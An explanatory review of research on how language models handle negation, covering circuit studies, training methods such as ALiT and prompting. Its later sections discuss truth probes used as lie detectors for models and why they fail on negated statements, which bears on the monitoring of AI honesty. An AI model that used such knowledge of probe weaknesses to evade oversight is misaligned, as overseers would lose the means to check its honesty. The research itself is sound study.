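In later layers, the MLPs turn the constructed meaning into a specific answer. Zhou and colleagues studied this step with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a small number of features that are often easier to interpret. For a prompt asking for operating systems that are not open source, one feature at layer 21 promoted "Windows" and ".exe". The researchers examined about 20 prompts by hand and found 13 such features across 8 of them, so there is much less evidence for this step than for the earlier ones.

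### Shortcut heads and Attention Sinking

If the middle layers carry the right meaning to the output position, the wrong answers must arise in later layers. Zhou and colleagues found that some attention heads in later layers raise the score of "frog" even when the prompt is negated. They call these shortcut heads because the heads respond to the association between "amphibian" and "frog" regardless of "not".

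A technique called Attention Sinking tests for shortcut heads. A head can normally attend to every earlier token, but Attention Sinking restricts it to the current token and the first one, which only marks the start of the text. The head can then no longer bring over anything from "amphibian", while the rest of the layer works as before. The intervention is fairly mild, since in the six models 64 to 80% of the last token's attention already goes to those two tokens.

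When the researchers blocked all attention heads from layer 17 onwards in this way, Llama-3.1's accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% without retraining. All six models improved, by 8 to 21 percentage points, and accuracy on affirmative prompts stayed close to normal. The researchers also blocked Llama's heads a few layers at a time. Accuracy fell sharply when they blocked heads around layer 14, rose with those around layer 17, and hardly changed with much later ones.

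The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the starting layer that worked best on the same prompts they used to report results. Even with these gains, every model still got about a third of the negated prompts wrong, so shortcut heads in late layers explain only part of the problem.

The result matters for oversight because a model's answer can be wrong while its middle layers hold the right information. A tool that reads those layers could in principle be more reliable than the answer.

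### A shared negation signal

Yoon and colleagues studied ordinary questions such as the one about Spain, mainly in Gemma 3-12B, a model trained to follow instructions. To trace how the effect of "not" travels through the model, they replaced the information passing between particular words with the corresponding information from the plain question. They then measured how far each replacement moved the balance between the new answer ("Paris") and the original one ("Madrid") back to its value for the plain question, with 0% meaning no effect and 100% a complete return.

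As in the amphibian prompt, "not" acted mainly through other words. In layers 8 to 11, information about "not" reached words such as "the capital of", which indicate the kind of answer needed. Replacing this information moved the balance by 15%. Those words then affected the last token in layers 22 to 25, where a replacement moved the balance by 22%. The direct route from "not" to the last token accounted for only 1%.

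The researchers then compared the last-token activations for each negated question with those for its plain version. The difference pointed in nearly the same direction whatever the question was about. At layer 22, its average cosine similarity to the mean difference, which Yoon and colleagues call the negation signal, was 0.85, where 1 would be an identical direction. The signal works like a general instruction to change the answer, which later layers carry out. It can't specify "Paris" or any other answer, since it is much the same for questions about capitals, colours and occupations.

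To test whether the signal has this effect, they subtracted it from the activations for negated questions that the model had handled correctly. This brought back the original answer in up to 49% of cases at the most effective layer.

Other models gave less clear results. Subtracting the signal at layer 24 brought the original answer back more often in Qwen3.5-9B but hardly moved the balance between the two answers, and it changed nothing in Llama 3.1-8B. The effect in Llama was strongest around layer 13, close to where Zhou and colleagues found the important heads in the base version of the same model. In follow-ups at earlier layers, subtracting the signal moved the balance by 21% in Llama (layer 14) but only 5% in Qwen (layer 16).

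### Weaker retrieval and a favoured substitute

After the signal arrives, three things change in Gemma's later layers. Heads that retrieve the original answer attend less to "Spain", the word they retrieve it from. Other heads attend more to the words that set the category. For a question about a colour, one of these heads favoured "color", "colour" and "pigment" rather than any particular colour. Certain MLP neurons also shift probability from the original answer to another candidate in the same category, such as "Paris".

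These components are only part of the mechanism. Resetting five heads to their values for the plain question moved the balance 21% of the way back, against 2% for randomly chosen heads. Resetting 256 neurons moved it 25% of the way, against almost nothing for random ones. Resetting both sets moved it 35% of the way, which leaves about two thirds of the change unexplained.

The neurons also suppress answers more than the word "substitute" suggests. When Yoon and colleagues doubled the change that negation causes in these neurons, both answers became less probable, and the new answer pulled ahead mainly because the original fell much further.

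Yoon and colleagues also tested whether negation preserves the category. They searched the activations for a few directions that control which answer the model prefers within a category. Replacing the values along these directions for "What is the capital of Spain?" with those for "What is the capital of France?" should move the model from "Madrid" towards "Paris". They also looked for directions that control the category itself, such as city or sport. Negation left the category values largely unchanged but shifted the values for individual answers in a similar direction whichever answer the question excluded. The shift was towards the answer the model gave most often under negation, so it is the internal counterpart of negation bias.

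### What differs when the answer stays the same

Negation changes the model's internal processing less when it fails and the model repeats its original answer. In one retrieval head that Yoon and colleagues examined, in layer 31 of Gemma 3-12B, the share of attention going to words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when negation succeeded, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it failed.

The difficulty of the questions can't explain why the drop is weaker when the model fails. In 150 questions that the model handled correctly with some negation cues, such as "never", and wrongly with others, the head still paid more attention to words like "Spain" in the failed versions (16.2%) than in the successful ones (8.5%).

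Even so, this head is better seen as a sign of failure than as its cause. In successful cases, resetting what it takes from words like "Spain" moved the balance by less than 1%. When the researchers removed what five retrieval heads took from those words in 606 failed cases, the model still repeated its original answer in 94.9% of them. Doubling the change in the 256 neurons reduced repetition to 58.6%, and combining the two interventions reduced it to 57.6%. In three other models, the combination left repetition between 54% and 67%.

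Strengthening the changes that negation already causes can fix many errors, which supports the view that the model's correction for negation is often too weak. Yoon and colleagues developed a training method, ALiT, based on the same view. It requires a stronger correction when the model is more confident in its original answer.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

Zhou and colleagues blame the errors on shortcut heads that override a working mechanism. Yoon and colleagues think the mechanism itself is often too weak. To some extent these explanations describe the same thing, because a model's final scores are roughly the sum of its components' contributions. Suppose association gives "frog" 8 points and negation gives "dog" 5, so "frog" wins. The answer would change if the 8 fell to 4 or the 5 rose to 10, so the association could be called too strong or the negation too weak. Attention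 Sinking reduces the support for "frog", and doubling the neurons' response increases the effect of negation.

There is still disagreement over where support for the wrong answer comes from. A shortcut head might be a retrieval head that negation failed to suppress. If so, cutting Gemma's retrieval heads off from "Spain" should have fixed many errors, but it fixed about 5%. Zhou and colleagues got larger gains by blocking every head in the later layers. Support for the wrong answer may therefore be spread over many more heads than the five that Yoon and colleagues selected, or it may come from MLPs in some prompts and from attention in others. Applying Attention Sinking to the questions about capitals would help decide between these explanations.

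The disagreement over suppression is partly about definitions. Zhou and colleagues looked for heads whose output actively lowers words related to the excluded idea. Yoon and colleagues also count heads that merely stop raising the original answer. That change wouldn't show up among the words a head lowers most, so the first method would miss it. This could explain why suppression looks secondary in one study and central in the other. Neither kind of suppression necessarily removes the concept from the model. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) could still detect concepts in Llama-3.1-8B's activations when a prompt had forbidden the model to mention them.

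The prompts also differ in how much the negation narrows the answer. An ordinary substance that is "not a gas" is a solid or a liquid, so a model has a fairly definite meaning to construct. "Not the capital of Spain" leaves almost every city in the world, so a model can hardly do better than pick one, and a habitual choice is usually correct. Both accounts could therefore be right about their own prompts.

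Some of the apparent construction in the amphibian study may also have been habit. "America" is a reasonable answer to "not in Asia", but a model that always favoured "America" when a prompt excluded a continent would give the same answer. Changing the excluded idea can distinguish the two explanations. A model that favours "solid" after "not a gas" and "gas" after "not a solid" is using the excluded idea, while a model that favours the same word both times, even when that word is the one excluded, is relying on habit.

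Both papers compare models with people, but the comparison doesn't settle the matter either. Yoon and colleagues cite evidence that people first retrieve the original meaning and then use it to work out what to exclude, which they contrast with what their models do. Zhou and colleagues cite brain research in support of construction. Both papers cite *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives* by Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues (2024). Coopmans, Mai and Martin (2024) summarize that study in *"Not" in the brain and behavior*, writing that people first interpret a negated adjective as if it were affirmative, then move towards the opposite meaning without fully reaching it. Stopping short of the opposite is often correct for an adjective, since a meal that is not good isn't necessarily bad. But an animal can't be partly an amphibian, so the finding may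 not carry over to the prompts that either group used.

### From small models to larger ones

The internal experiments cover models of about 4 to 12 billion parameters. For Gemma 3-27B, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, Yoon and colleagues examined only the answers, which show the kind of errors that the mechanism in Gemma 3-12B would produce. But similar errors can have different causes, and outside researchers can't run internal experiments on a closed model.

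Research on other tasks gives some reason to expect models of different sizes to compute negation in similar ways. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) compared models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on four simple tasks that did not involve negation, such as working out which of two people received a gift. Larger models tended to use the same procedure as smaller ones, though with more components, and the attention heads responsible could change during training.

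A component's function is more likely to carry over between models than its exact location. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) separates claims about function from claims about location and tests both on attention heads that attend to the previous token. Across four sizes of the Pythia model, with nine training runs each, these heads appeared at about the same point in training but in different layers. By this standard, it is safer to predict that a new model's middle layers combine "not" with the word it negates than to predict that layer 14 does.

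A third causal study, *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026), fits this pattern. It found that the heads with the most influence on negation in GPT-2 Small were in layers 4 to 6 of 12, about the same relative depth as layer 14 of 32 in Llama or layers 22 to 25 of 48 in Gemma. Switching these heads off weakened the model's response to negation on the researchers' own sentences but slightly strengthened it on an outside benchmark, so the heads' effect seems to depend on the text.

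A model's design may matter as much as its size. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared Pythia with Qwen2.5, whose heads share part of their computation in groups. Switching off one head was enough to remove 80% of Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a set of simple facts, while Pythia-6.9B, which is almost the same size, lost that much only after 93 heads were switched off. The two families also differ in their training data, so the shared computation may not fully explain this gap. Still, a negation mechanism that depends on a few heads in one model could be spread across dozens in another, in which case blocking a fixed set of heads would affect the two models very differently.

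Written reasoning might also change how a model arrives at its answer. If a model first writes "The capital of Spain is Madrid, so I need a different city", the excluded answer is in its text. The heads that Yan and Jia studied, which make words already on a list less likely, could then act on "Madrid" directly.

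## Training and prompting models to handle negation

Small models often detect "not", but the word's effect is too weak to change their answers. Attention Sinking fixes some of these errors without retraining. Most other remedies train the model further or change its input text.

### Penalizing the wrong word

*Understanding by Understanding Not* (Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues, 2021) applied unlikelihood training to negation in BERT. This method lowers the probability of a word that would be wrong, whereas ordinary training raises the probability of the word that comes next in a text.

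Each of their training examples has two sentences, such as "Humans have a rational soul" and "Humans do not have a rational ...", with a gap at the end. If the first sentence is true, putting "soul" in the gap makes the second one false. Training therefore pushes down p, the probability BERT gives to "soul", by minimizing the loss

L = −log(1 − p)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 2.3 when p is 0.9 and only 0.1 when p is 0.1.

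The training includes the first sentence because a negated sentence taken from a text may well be true. Nothing in "He did not advocate navigational improvements" shows that "improvements" is the wrong word. When Hosseini and colleagues left out the first sentence, errors stayed about the same on two of their four groups of facts. Errors fell on the other two, but no further than in a version of the training without the unlikelihood loss.

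To protect BERT's other abilities, they added examples in which the second sentence repeats the first. A second loss penalized any departure from BERT's original predictions on these examples. It used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical.

Before training, the smaller BERT ranked the forbidden word first in about 9% of Kassner and Schütze's negated sentences, averaged over the four groups. Training cut this to 4% and left the model's accuracy on the affirmative sentences almost unchanged. After "iOS is not developed by", for example, its first choice changed from "Apple" to "Microsoft". The gains didn't carry over well to entailment, where accuracy on negated items rose from 65% to 74% in the smallest of three datasets but by less than 2 points in the others. The same training settings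 didn't improve the larger BERT. A higher learning rate reduced its errors but left it recalling fewer ordinary facts.

The loss rules out one word without indicating what kind of word should replace it. In one example, the trained model's top choices after "Charles Nodier did not die in" were "vain", "error" and "doubt", none of which is a place. The test doesn't detect this problem because it checks only that the forbidden word is gone. As Rezaei and Blanco (2025) point out in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, a model could get a perfect score by answering at random whenever a sentence contains a negation.

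### Learning from neighbouring sentences

Rezaei and Blanco designed two training tasks that need no human labels, only consecutive sentences from Wikipedia. In the first, the model reads one sentence and predicts whether the next one contains a negation cue. For example, "The weather report showed sunny skies" is followed by "But it didn't stay that way", so the right answer is yes.

In the second task, the model takes two sentences and predicts whether the second actually followed the first. The false examples come from adding or removing a negation. For example, "It didn't display any images" follows "The computer screen stayed blank", but "It displayed some images" does not. A model that ignores negation will have difficulty telling these two continuations apart.

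Rezaei and Blanco first tried having GPT-4 and Llama-2 add and remove the negations. Both models kept changing other words too, which preserved the sentence's meaning. The researchers instead used grammatical rules, which worked in 96 of the 100 cases they checked.

The researchers trained BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same kind, on up to a million sentence pairs and then tested them on CondaQA, the reading comprehension dataset. The second task generally helped more. It raised the share of questions the smaller RoBERTa answered correctly from 48 to 57%, and the share of groups in which it answered every version correctly from 2 to 18%. For the larger RoBERTa, these shares rose from 65 to 68% and from 30 to 34%.

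Training on both tasks together gave the larger RoBERTa its best CondaQA scores, with 68.3% of questions and 34.8% of groups correct. But its accuracy on one large set of ordinary facts fell from 15.5% to 3.7%, a loss that tests of negation alone would have missed. Training on either task by itself did not cause a comparable drop.

In 2026, Tan and Blanco extended the first task to all 214 of their negation cues and to Llama models with up to 3 billion parameters. Training on affixal cues such as "unable" gave the best CondaQA results, even when the researchers used six cues of each type and the same number of examples per cue.

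Their largest gain was in the larger RoBERTa, which went from 54% to 68%. In a control experiment, the same model trained only on affirmative sentences reached 64%, so the part of the gain that depends on negation may be closer to 4 points than 14. The low starting point may also reflect how long the model trained on CondaQA itself. In *Paraphrasing in Affirmative Terms Improves Negation Understanding*, Rezaei and Blanco (2024) got 65% from an untreated RoBERTa where an earlier study had got 54%. They attribute the difference to making 18 passes through the data instead of 10.

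The Llama models gained less on CondaQA. The 1-billion-parameter version rose from 48.6 to 50.1%, and the 3-billion version from 58.9 to 59.6%, which was not statistically significant. The control training made both worse, so extra training alone doesn't explain their gains. The larger Llama improved more on ScoNe-NLI, a test of entailment and scope, rising from 53 to 64%.

### Adding an affirmative paraphrase

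Rezaei and Blanco (2024) mainly proposed giving the model both the negated sentence and a paraphrase without negation, written by a second model. For example, "The island became completely uninhabited" is paraphrased as "The island became vacant".

The paraphrases came from two sources. One was a model trained to write affirmative versions. The other was a general paraphrasing model that wrote five versions, of which the first without a negation cue was used. The larger RoBERTa's score on CondaQA rose from 64.9% to 67.1% with paraphrases from the first model and to 66.4% with those from the second. Repeating the negated sentence gave only 65.2%, so most of the benefit came from the rewording and not from pointing the model to the right sentence.

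This method takes more work to run than further pre-training, because every negated input needs a paraphrase. The model also comes to depend on the paraphrases. When trained with them but tested without them, it scored 62.8%, lower than a model trained without them.

The paraphrases are also unreliable. When Rezaei and Blanco checked 100 paraphrases from the specialized model, only 64% kept the original meaning and 23% still contained a negation. Some just dropped the negative word, turning "the unpopular central government" into "the central government". The general model kept the meaning 83% of the time, but 46% of its outputs still contained a negation.

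This is difficult partly because English often has no affirmative word that means exactly what the negated phrase means. Replacing "not happy" with "sad", for example, swaps the contradictory of "happy" for a contrary, since a person can be neither happy nor sad. A reading comprehension model can still use such a paraphrase because it also receives the original sentence, but a fact-checker given only the paraphrase would be checking a different claim.

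### ALiT: strengthening the model's own correction

Yoon and colleagues found that models often correct too weakly for negation, and built Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT) on that finding. ALiT derives the new answer from the model's own scores. It measures how "not" already changes them, enlarges that change until another answer clearly scores highest, and trains the model to produce the result.

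The method starts from the logits for the first token of the answer, taken from an unmodified copy of the model. One list of logits comes from the plain question and another from the negated question. The training target is

target(β) = plain + β × (negated − plain)

The multiplier β is at least 1. When β is 1, the target is the model's current output for the negated question. Larger values extend the change in the same direction.

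β depends on the model's confidence. Let m be the gap between the two highest logits on the plain question. ALiT picks the smallest β at which some other token leads the original answer by at least αm. Yoon and colleagues set α to 1, so the new answer must lead the original by at least as much as the original led the runner-up.

Suppose a model considers only two answers to the question about the capital of Spain. The logits in this table are invented.

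| | Madrid | Paris | Lead of Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 12 | 6 | −6 |
| Negated question (β = 1) | 9 | 7 | −2 |
| Target with β = 2 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Target with β = 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |

Adding "not" lowers the score of "Madrid" by 3 points and raises that of "Paris" by 1, but "Madrid" still leads by 2, so the model repeats it. Doubling these changes would put "Paris" ahead by 2. ALiT requires a lead of m, which is 6 here, so it triples them (β = 3).

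With two answers, the calculation can be written as a formula. If "not" shifts the balance towards "Paris" by s points, the lead of "Paris" in the target is βs − m. Setting this equal to αm gives

β = (1 + α)m / s

In the example, β is 2 × 6 / 4 = 3. If "Madrid" had led by only 2 points on the plain question, the formula would give β = 1. The model's ordinary response to "not" would already be strong enough, and ALiT would leave the target unchanged.

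The next step is to convert the target logits into probabilities and train the model to match them. In the example, the model starts by giving "Madrid" a probability of 88% on the negated question, while the target gives it about 0.2%. The full loss is

loss = KL(trained model, negated question ‖ target) + 4 × KL(original model, plain question ‖ trained model, plain question)

The first term is about 4.9 at the start of training in the example and reaches zero when the model matches the target. Because the trained model comes first in this term, the penalty is largest where the model gives a high probability to a token that is very unlikely under the target, as with "Madrid" here. The second term keeps the answers to plain questions close to what they were.

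Two exceptions limit the method. Yoon and colleagues capped β at 20, so if the model responds very weakly to "not", the correction may fall short of the required lead. They set β to 1 if "not" has no effect or changes the scores in a way that never lets another answer win. The target is then the model's existing output, including its wrong answer. ALiT can therefore strengthen a correction only when "not" already moves the scores in the right direction. This may exclude few cases, since "not" nearly always did so in Zhou and colleagues' tests of other small models.

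### ALiT compared with other training methods

Yoon and colleagues tested ALiT on Gemma 3-12B against three other methods. The first was unlikelihood training on the original answer, without the accompanying true sentence that Hosseini and colleagues used. The second was supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to give a particular alternative, such as "Paris". The third was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it to prefer the alternative to the original answer. The last two methods used alternatives picked at random from the model's answers to other questions of the same type.

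All four methods used the same 14,951 pairs of prompts from PopQA, the dataset of factual questions, and the same penalty for changing answers to plain questions. In the table, "other" is the average over the benchmark's remaining five datasets. Diversity is 100% minus the percentage of responses in a category that give the most common answer.

| Method | Answer changed, PopQA (%) | Right kind, PopQA (%) | Diversity, PopQA (%) | Answer changed, other (%) | Right kind, other (%) | Diversity, other (%) |
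|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 58.1 | 99.7 | 90.9 | 46.9 | 96.6 | 80.1 |
| ALiT | 96.6 | 99.9 | 86.5 | 85.0 | 97.6 | 76.3 |
| Unlikelihood | 99.9 | 54.0 | 75.2 | 89.4 | 57.7 | 84.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.8 | 100.0 | 8.0 | 86.5 | 99.1 | 39.1 |
| DPO | 100.0 | 42.8 | 73.6 | 99.2 | 52.6 | 83.7 |

DPO and unlikelihood training made the model change its answer most often, but about half of the new answers were of the wrong kind. Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of PopQA questions on which the model switched to another answer of the right kind. That share was 58% for the untrained model. ALiT raised it to 96%, while unlikelihood training lowered it to 54% and DPO to 43%.

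Unlikelihood training probably fails for the same reason that BERT produced "vain". It lowers the probability of "Madrid", but nothing in the loss for negated questions shifts the lost probability to other cities.

DPO does train on an alternative answer, but its loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of "Madrid" by 20 and that of "Paris" by 5. The gap shifts by 15 in favour of "Paris", so the loss falls, but both cities have become less likely and an unrelated word can overtake them. This is a known failure of DPO and would explain the results, although Yoon and colleagues did not test this explanation.

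After supervised fine-tuning, the model still gives the right kind of answer, but its answers are less varied. On PopQA, a single answer made up 92% of the model's responses in an average category. The likely cause is that the alternatives were chosen at random. Since an alternative is related to the question only by type, the model does best by learning much the same probabilities for every question of that type. It then outputs the most probable answer, which is nearly always the same one.

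A model that always gives the same answer fails exactly when that is the answer it should avoid. Supervised fine-tuning raised the rate of changed answers from 53 to 95% when the original answer differed from the model's usual answer, but lowered it from 34 to 19% when the two were the same.

ALiT avoids most of these problems because its target comes from the model's own response to "not", which already tends to stay within the category. Its side effects were small. Diversity fell by about 4 points, the average score on four general benchmarks fell from 78.0% to 77.7%, and accuracy on plain questions hardly changed. The improvement also extended to questions about images and invented people, although all the training questions were about real-world facts.

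It is less clear how far ALiT reduces the reliance on a favourite answer. Yoon and colleagues report that the rate of changed answers rose to 67% when the original answer differed from the favourite and to 40% when it matched. These figures are hard to reconcile with overall rates of 85% and 97%, because an overall rate should fall between the rates for the two cases.

The comparison also covers only one model, and the rival methods might do better with other settings or with alternatives chosen to suit each question. The scores don't measure whether a new answer is correct. ALiT also needs a plain version of every negated training question. Yoon and colleagues did not test it on scope or entailment, so it may have taught the model to avoid an answer without improving its understanding of longer negated sentences.

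### Warnings, personas and written reasoning

Prompting takes much less compute than training and works on closed models. Barreto and Jana (2025), in *This is not a Disimprovement*, asked models whether statements were true or false and tested four additions to the prompt, each a sentence or two long. Two warned the model to watch for negation, and one of these listed words such as "not" and "never". The other two assigned a persona, such as an expert in analysing negation.

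The test used about 90,000 statements from a dataset that García-Ferrero and colleagues published in 2023. According to Hasan and colleagues, the earlier work found that fine-tuning improved models' handling of negation but didn't fully solve the problem. Prompting helped less than fine-tuning. The largest overall gain from any of the four prompt additions was about 3 points, in IBM's Granite-3.0-2B, whose accuracy rose from 57.8% to 60.9%. In Qwen2.5-14B, one warning raised accuracy from 66.9% to 68.6%, but the other three additions lowered it, and all four lowered it in Qwen1.5-1.8B.

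Barreto and Jana also report that a warning raised Granite's accuracy from 7 to 32% on what they call distractor negation, which swaps a key word instead of adding "not". For example, "A study may be a document in certain contexts" becomes "A use may be a document in certain contexts". A model could score higher on false statements like this one merely by answering "false" more often. Qwen1.5-1.8B's results fit that explanation, since the same warning raised its accuracy on these items from 4 to 17% while its overall accuracy fell from 54 to 50%.

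The order of the prompt mattered about as much as its content. Moving the warning to the other side of the question raised accuracy by about 2 points in one of the two Qwen1.5 models tested and lowered it by about 2 points in the other. A developer who relies on a warning would therefore have to test the exact prompt on the exact model.

The warning that listed negation words did make most of the models pay more attention to them. In Qwen2.5-14B, total attention to the last negation word rose by about a third, but accuracy fell slightly, from 66.9% to 66.3%. This fits the evidence that "not" acts mainly through other words in the sentence. More attention to the word itself doesn't ensure that the model combines it correctly with the rest.

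Barreto and Jana scored only the first token of each answer, so the models could not reason in writing before answering. In 2023, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, in *Assessing Step-by-Step Reasoning against Lexical Negation*, tested dozens of models on logical arguments, some about fictional things, and found that step-by-step reasoning did not make the models robust to negation. The near-perfect scores on Bao and colleagues' rule sets suggest that current models can do better than this, but neither Ye's study nor Bao's tested whether reasoning fixes a leading model's errors on ordinary negated questions.

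### Whether training makes truth easier to probe

A model that has learned to answer negated questions might also represent the truth of negated statements more clearly, which would make that truth easier to read from its activations. None of the training studies described here checked this, since they measured the models' answers and did not fit truth probes before and after training.

Training with ALiT wouldn't necessarily improve truth probes. Its loss depends only on the probabilities of the answers, so training could lower it by changing the last few layers while leaving the activations in earlier layers much the same. A probe that reads those earlier layers would then work no better. ALiT also trains the model on questions, whereas a truth probe usually reads complete statements.

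Making the shared negation signal stronger would not fix an inverted probe either. If training adds the same vector c to the activations of every negated statement and the probe stays the same, all their scores shift by w · c and their order does not change. A probe with an AUROC of 0.079 on negated statements would keep that AUROC. To fix the inversion, training would have to change how the model combines "not" with the rest of the sentence, so that the true statement "Paris is not in Australia" scores above the false statement "Paris is not in France".

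Better answers from a model don't show that a probe has become more reliable. A direct test would fit one probe before ALiT and another after, both to Gemma 3-12B's activations on affirmative statements, and compare their AUROC on negated statements.

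## Truth probes trained on affirmative sentences

Early truth probes were trained on labelled sentences, almost all of them affirmative. They worked fairly well on other affirmative sentences, even ones about subjects missing from their training data, but on negated sentences some probes did worse than guessing. Researchers disagree about whether the fault lies in the probes, their training data or the models.

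### Azaria and Mitchell's probe

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) starts from the idea that keeping track of truth helps a model predict text. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a text may well call this a misconception, while after "The Earth orbits the sun" it is more likely to discuss the other planets. A model that predicts both continuations well should therefore represent somewhere in its activations whether a statement is true.

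They compiled 6,084 sentences on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics they took a true sentence from a table, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and made a false one by substituting a value from another row, such as 34. ChatGPT wrote the scientific facts and a false opposite for each, and two people checked the results.

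The researchers ran each sentence through a model and recorded the activations at the last word. Their probe, a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, turned these activations into a score between 0 and 1. Scores above 0.5 counted as "true". Such a network can detect more complicated patterns than a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations.

To check that the probe had not just learned facts about one subject, Azaria and Mitchell trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best of five layers, its accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama-2-7B. When the researchers instead gave OPT a few labelled examples and asked it whether a sentence was true, it got only about 54% right.

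Holding out a topic changes what the test sentences are about but not their polarity. The paper also lists the probe's scores for some extra sentences, including two negated ones: "Humans don't need water" (0.03) and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress" (0.08). Both scores are correctly low, but the list contains no true negated sentence, so a probe that gave every negated sentence a low score would have done just as well.

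### The same facts with "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30B, a 60-layer model. They trained ten probes for each test and kept the most accurate. They then negated some of Azaria and Mitchell's sentences about scientific facts and companies, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

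The table gives the probes' accuracy at three late layers. In the "affirmative training" columns, the probes learned only from the original datasets on other topics. In the "extended training" columns, they also learned from the affirmative originals of the test sentences and from negated sentences on the other topic (companies when testing facts, facts when testing companies).

| Layer | Facts (%) | Negated facts, affirmative training (%) | Negated facts, extended training (%) | Companies (%) | Negated companies, affirmative training (%) | Negated companies, extended training (%) |
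|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 | 72.2 | 55.5 | 56.7 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 | 76.6 | 46.0 | 62.9 |
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 | 74.2 | 43.1 | 59.6 |

About half of the negated sentences are true, so guessing would get about 50% right. The probes trained on affirmative sentences scored below that in five of six cases, most clearly on scientific facts.

The XOR column in the table of Paris sentences shows how this can happen. A probe that detected only whether the things in a sentence belong together would label "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" true, because the earth, orbiting and the sun belong together. If it got 82% of affirmative sentences right, it should get about 18% of their negations right. The measured 37% lies between 18% and chance, which suggests that the probes picked up a mixture of features.

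A rough calculation gives the proportions. When half the sentences are true,

accuracy = ½ + ½ × (share of true sentences accepted − share of false sentences accepted)

At layer 56, the probe accepted true affirmative sentences 64 percentage points more often than false ones, but it accepted true negated sentences 25 points less often than false negated ones. If truth contributes *a* points to this difference and belonging together contributes *b*, as in the earlier formula for a mixed probe, then *a* + *b* = 64 and *a* − *b* = −25, so *a* is about 19 and *b* about 45. On this estimate, belonging together counted for more than twice as much as truth. The calculation assumes that the two effects add up and that "not" has no other effect on the scores.

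### Why more training helped so little

Even with extended training, the probes classified only 53 to 60% of the negated facts correctly. Levinstein and Herrmann found this surprising, since the training data for these probes included every tested fact in its affirmative form. They concluded that the original probes had probably learned some feature other than truth.

However, the new training data may not have helped much. For the test on negated facts, the training set contained 550 negated sentences about companies and about 16,000 other sentences, so only about 3% of the examples penalized a probe for ignoring "not". The affirmative originals could even have done harm, because a network that memorizes "The earth orbits the sun" as true may also classify the negated version as true, since it has nearly the same words.

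The cut-off of 0.5 could also be part of the problem. If "not" pushed every score below 0.5, the probe would label all negated sentences false and get about half of them right, even if it scored every true one above every false one. AUROC would reveal this because it doesn't depend on a cut-off, but Levinstein and Herrmann report accuracy. Azaria and Mitchell had already found a similar problem with sentences that OPT generated itself. Raising the cut-off to about 0.88 improved their probe's accuracy at one layer from 64% to 71%.

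### Stand-ins for truth

Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that labelled data can never fully solve the problem. They compare truth probes with an image classifier trained to tell cows from camels. If all the cows in its training images stand on grass and all the camels on sand, the classifier may learn to tell grass from sand instead, and would then call a cow on a beach a camel.

Among the many possible stand-ins for truth, they list "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed", "true and can be easily verified online" and "accepted by the scientific community". A probe that had learned any of these would have done well on the original datasets.

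More varied training data can eliminate some of the stand-ins. The experiment on negated sentences already counts against the first one, "true and contains no negation", as a full explanation. A probe for it would reject every negated sentence and score about 50%, but the actual score was 37%. To fall that far below chance, a probe has to accept false negated sentences more often than true ones.

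"True and commonly believed" is harder to rule out. Researchers would need correctly labeled sentences that are true but not commonly believed. Some exist, because experts know things that most people don't, but "accepted by the scientific community" would fit those labels too. To rule that out, researchers would need truths that science has not yet accepted, which they cannot reliably label.

Labelling errors make the problem worse. Azaria and Mitchell's dataset includes the sentence "Humans have five senses: sight, smell, hearing, taste, and touch", which many people believe but which isn't clearly true. If the sentence is labelled "true", a probe for common belief fits the label better than a probe for truth would.

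This is a serious limitation for oversight, because people most need a truth probe when a model has information they lack, and a probe that detects common belief would fail in those cases.

A later paper, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), suggests that models represent belief and truth differently. It trained one probe to separate true statements from false ones, and another to separate what people of a past era believed from what was false even by their standards. The two probes' directions were nearly at right angles, so the truth probe was not simply detecting what people once believed. It could still be detecting what people believe today, which matches the truth far more often on simple facts.

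### Training on statements and their opposites

Marks and Tegmark replied to the criticism with cleaner data and a change to the training set. They used short, unambiguous statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, and tested three sizes of LLaMA-2. They trained some probes on one kind of statement alone and others on the same statements plus their opposites, which they made by adding "not" to statements about cities and replacing "larger" with "smaller" in statements about numbers.

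As the Paris table showed, negation breaks the link between whether a statement is true and whether its terms belong together, so a probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements has to use another feature. Averaged over the other datasets, training on either kind of opposites improved accuracy. For probes trained on cities, most of the gain was on negated statements about Spanish words, so the probes had learned something about "not" that carried over to a new subject. The gain from training on numbers is more surprising, because those statements contain no "not" and look different from the rest. In the two larger models, probes trained on "larger" and "smaller" together classified more than 95% of the affirmative statements about Spanish words correctly.

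Probes also transferred better in larger models. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements containing "larger" separated in the opposite direction to those containing "smaller", but in the 70-billion-parameter model both separated in the same direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that small models mostly represent surface features and larger ones more abstract properties, such as truth.

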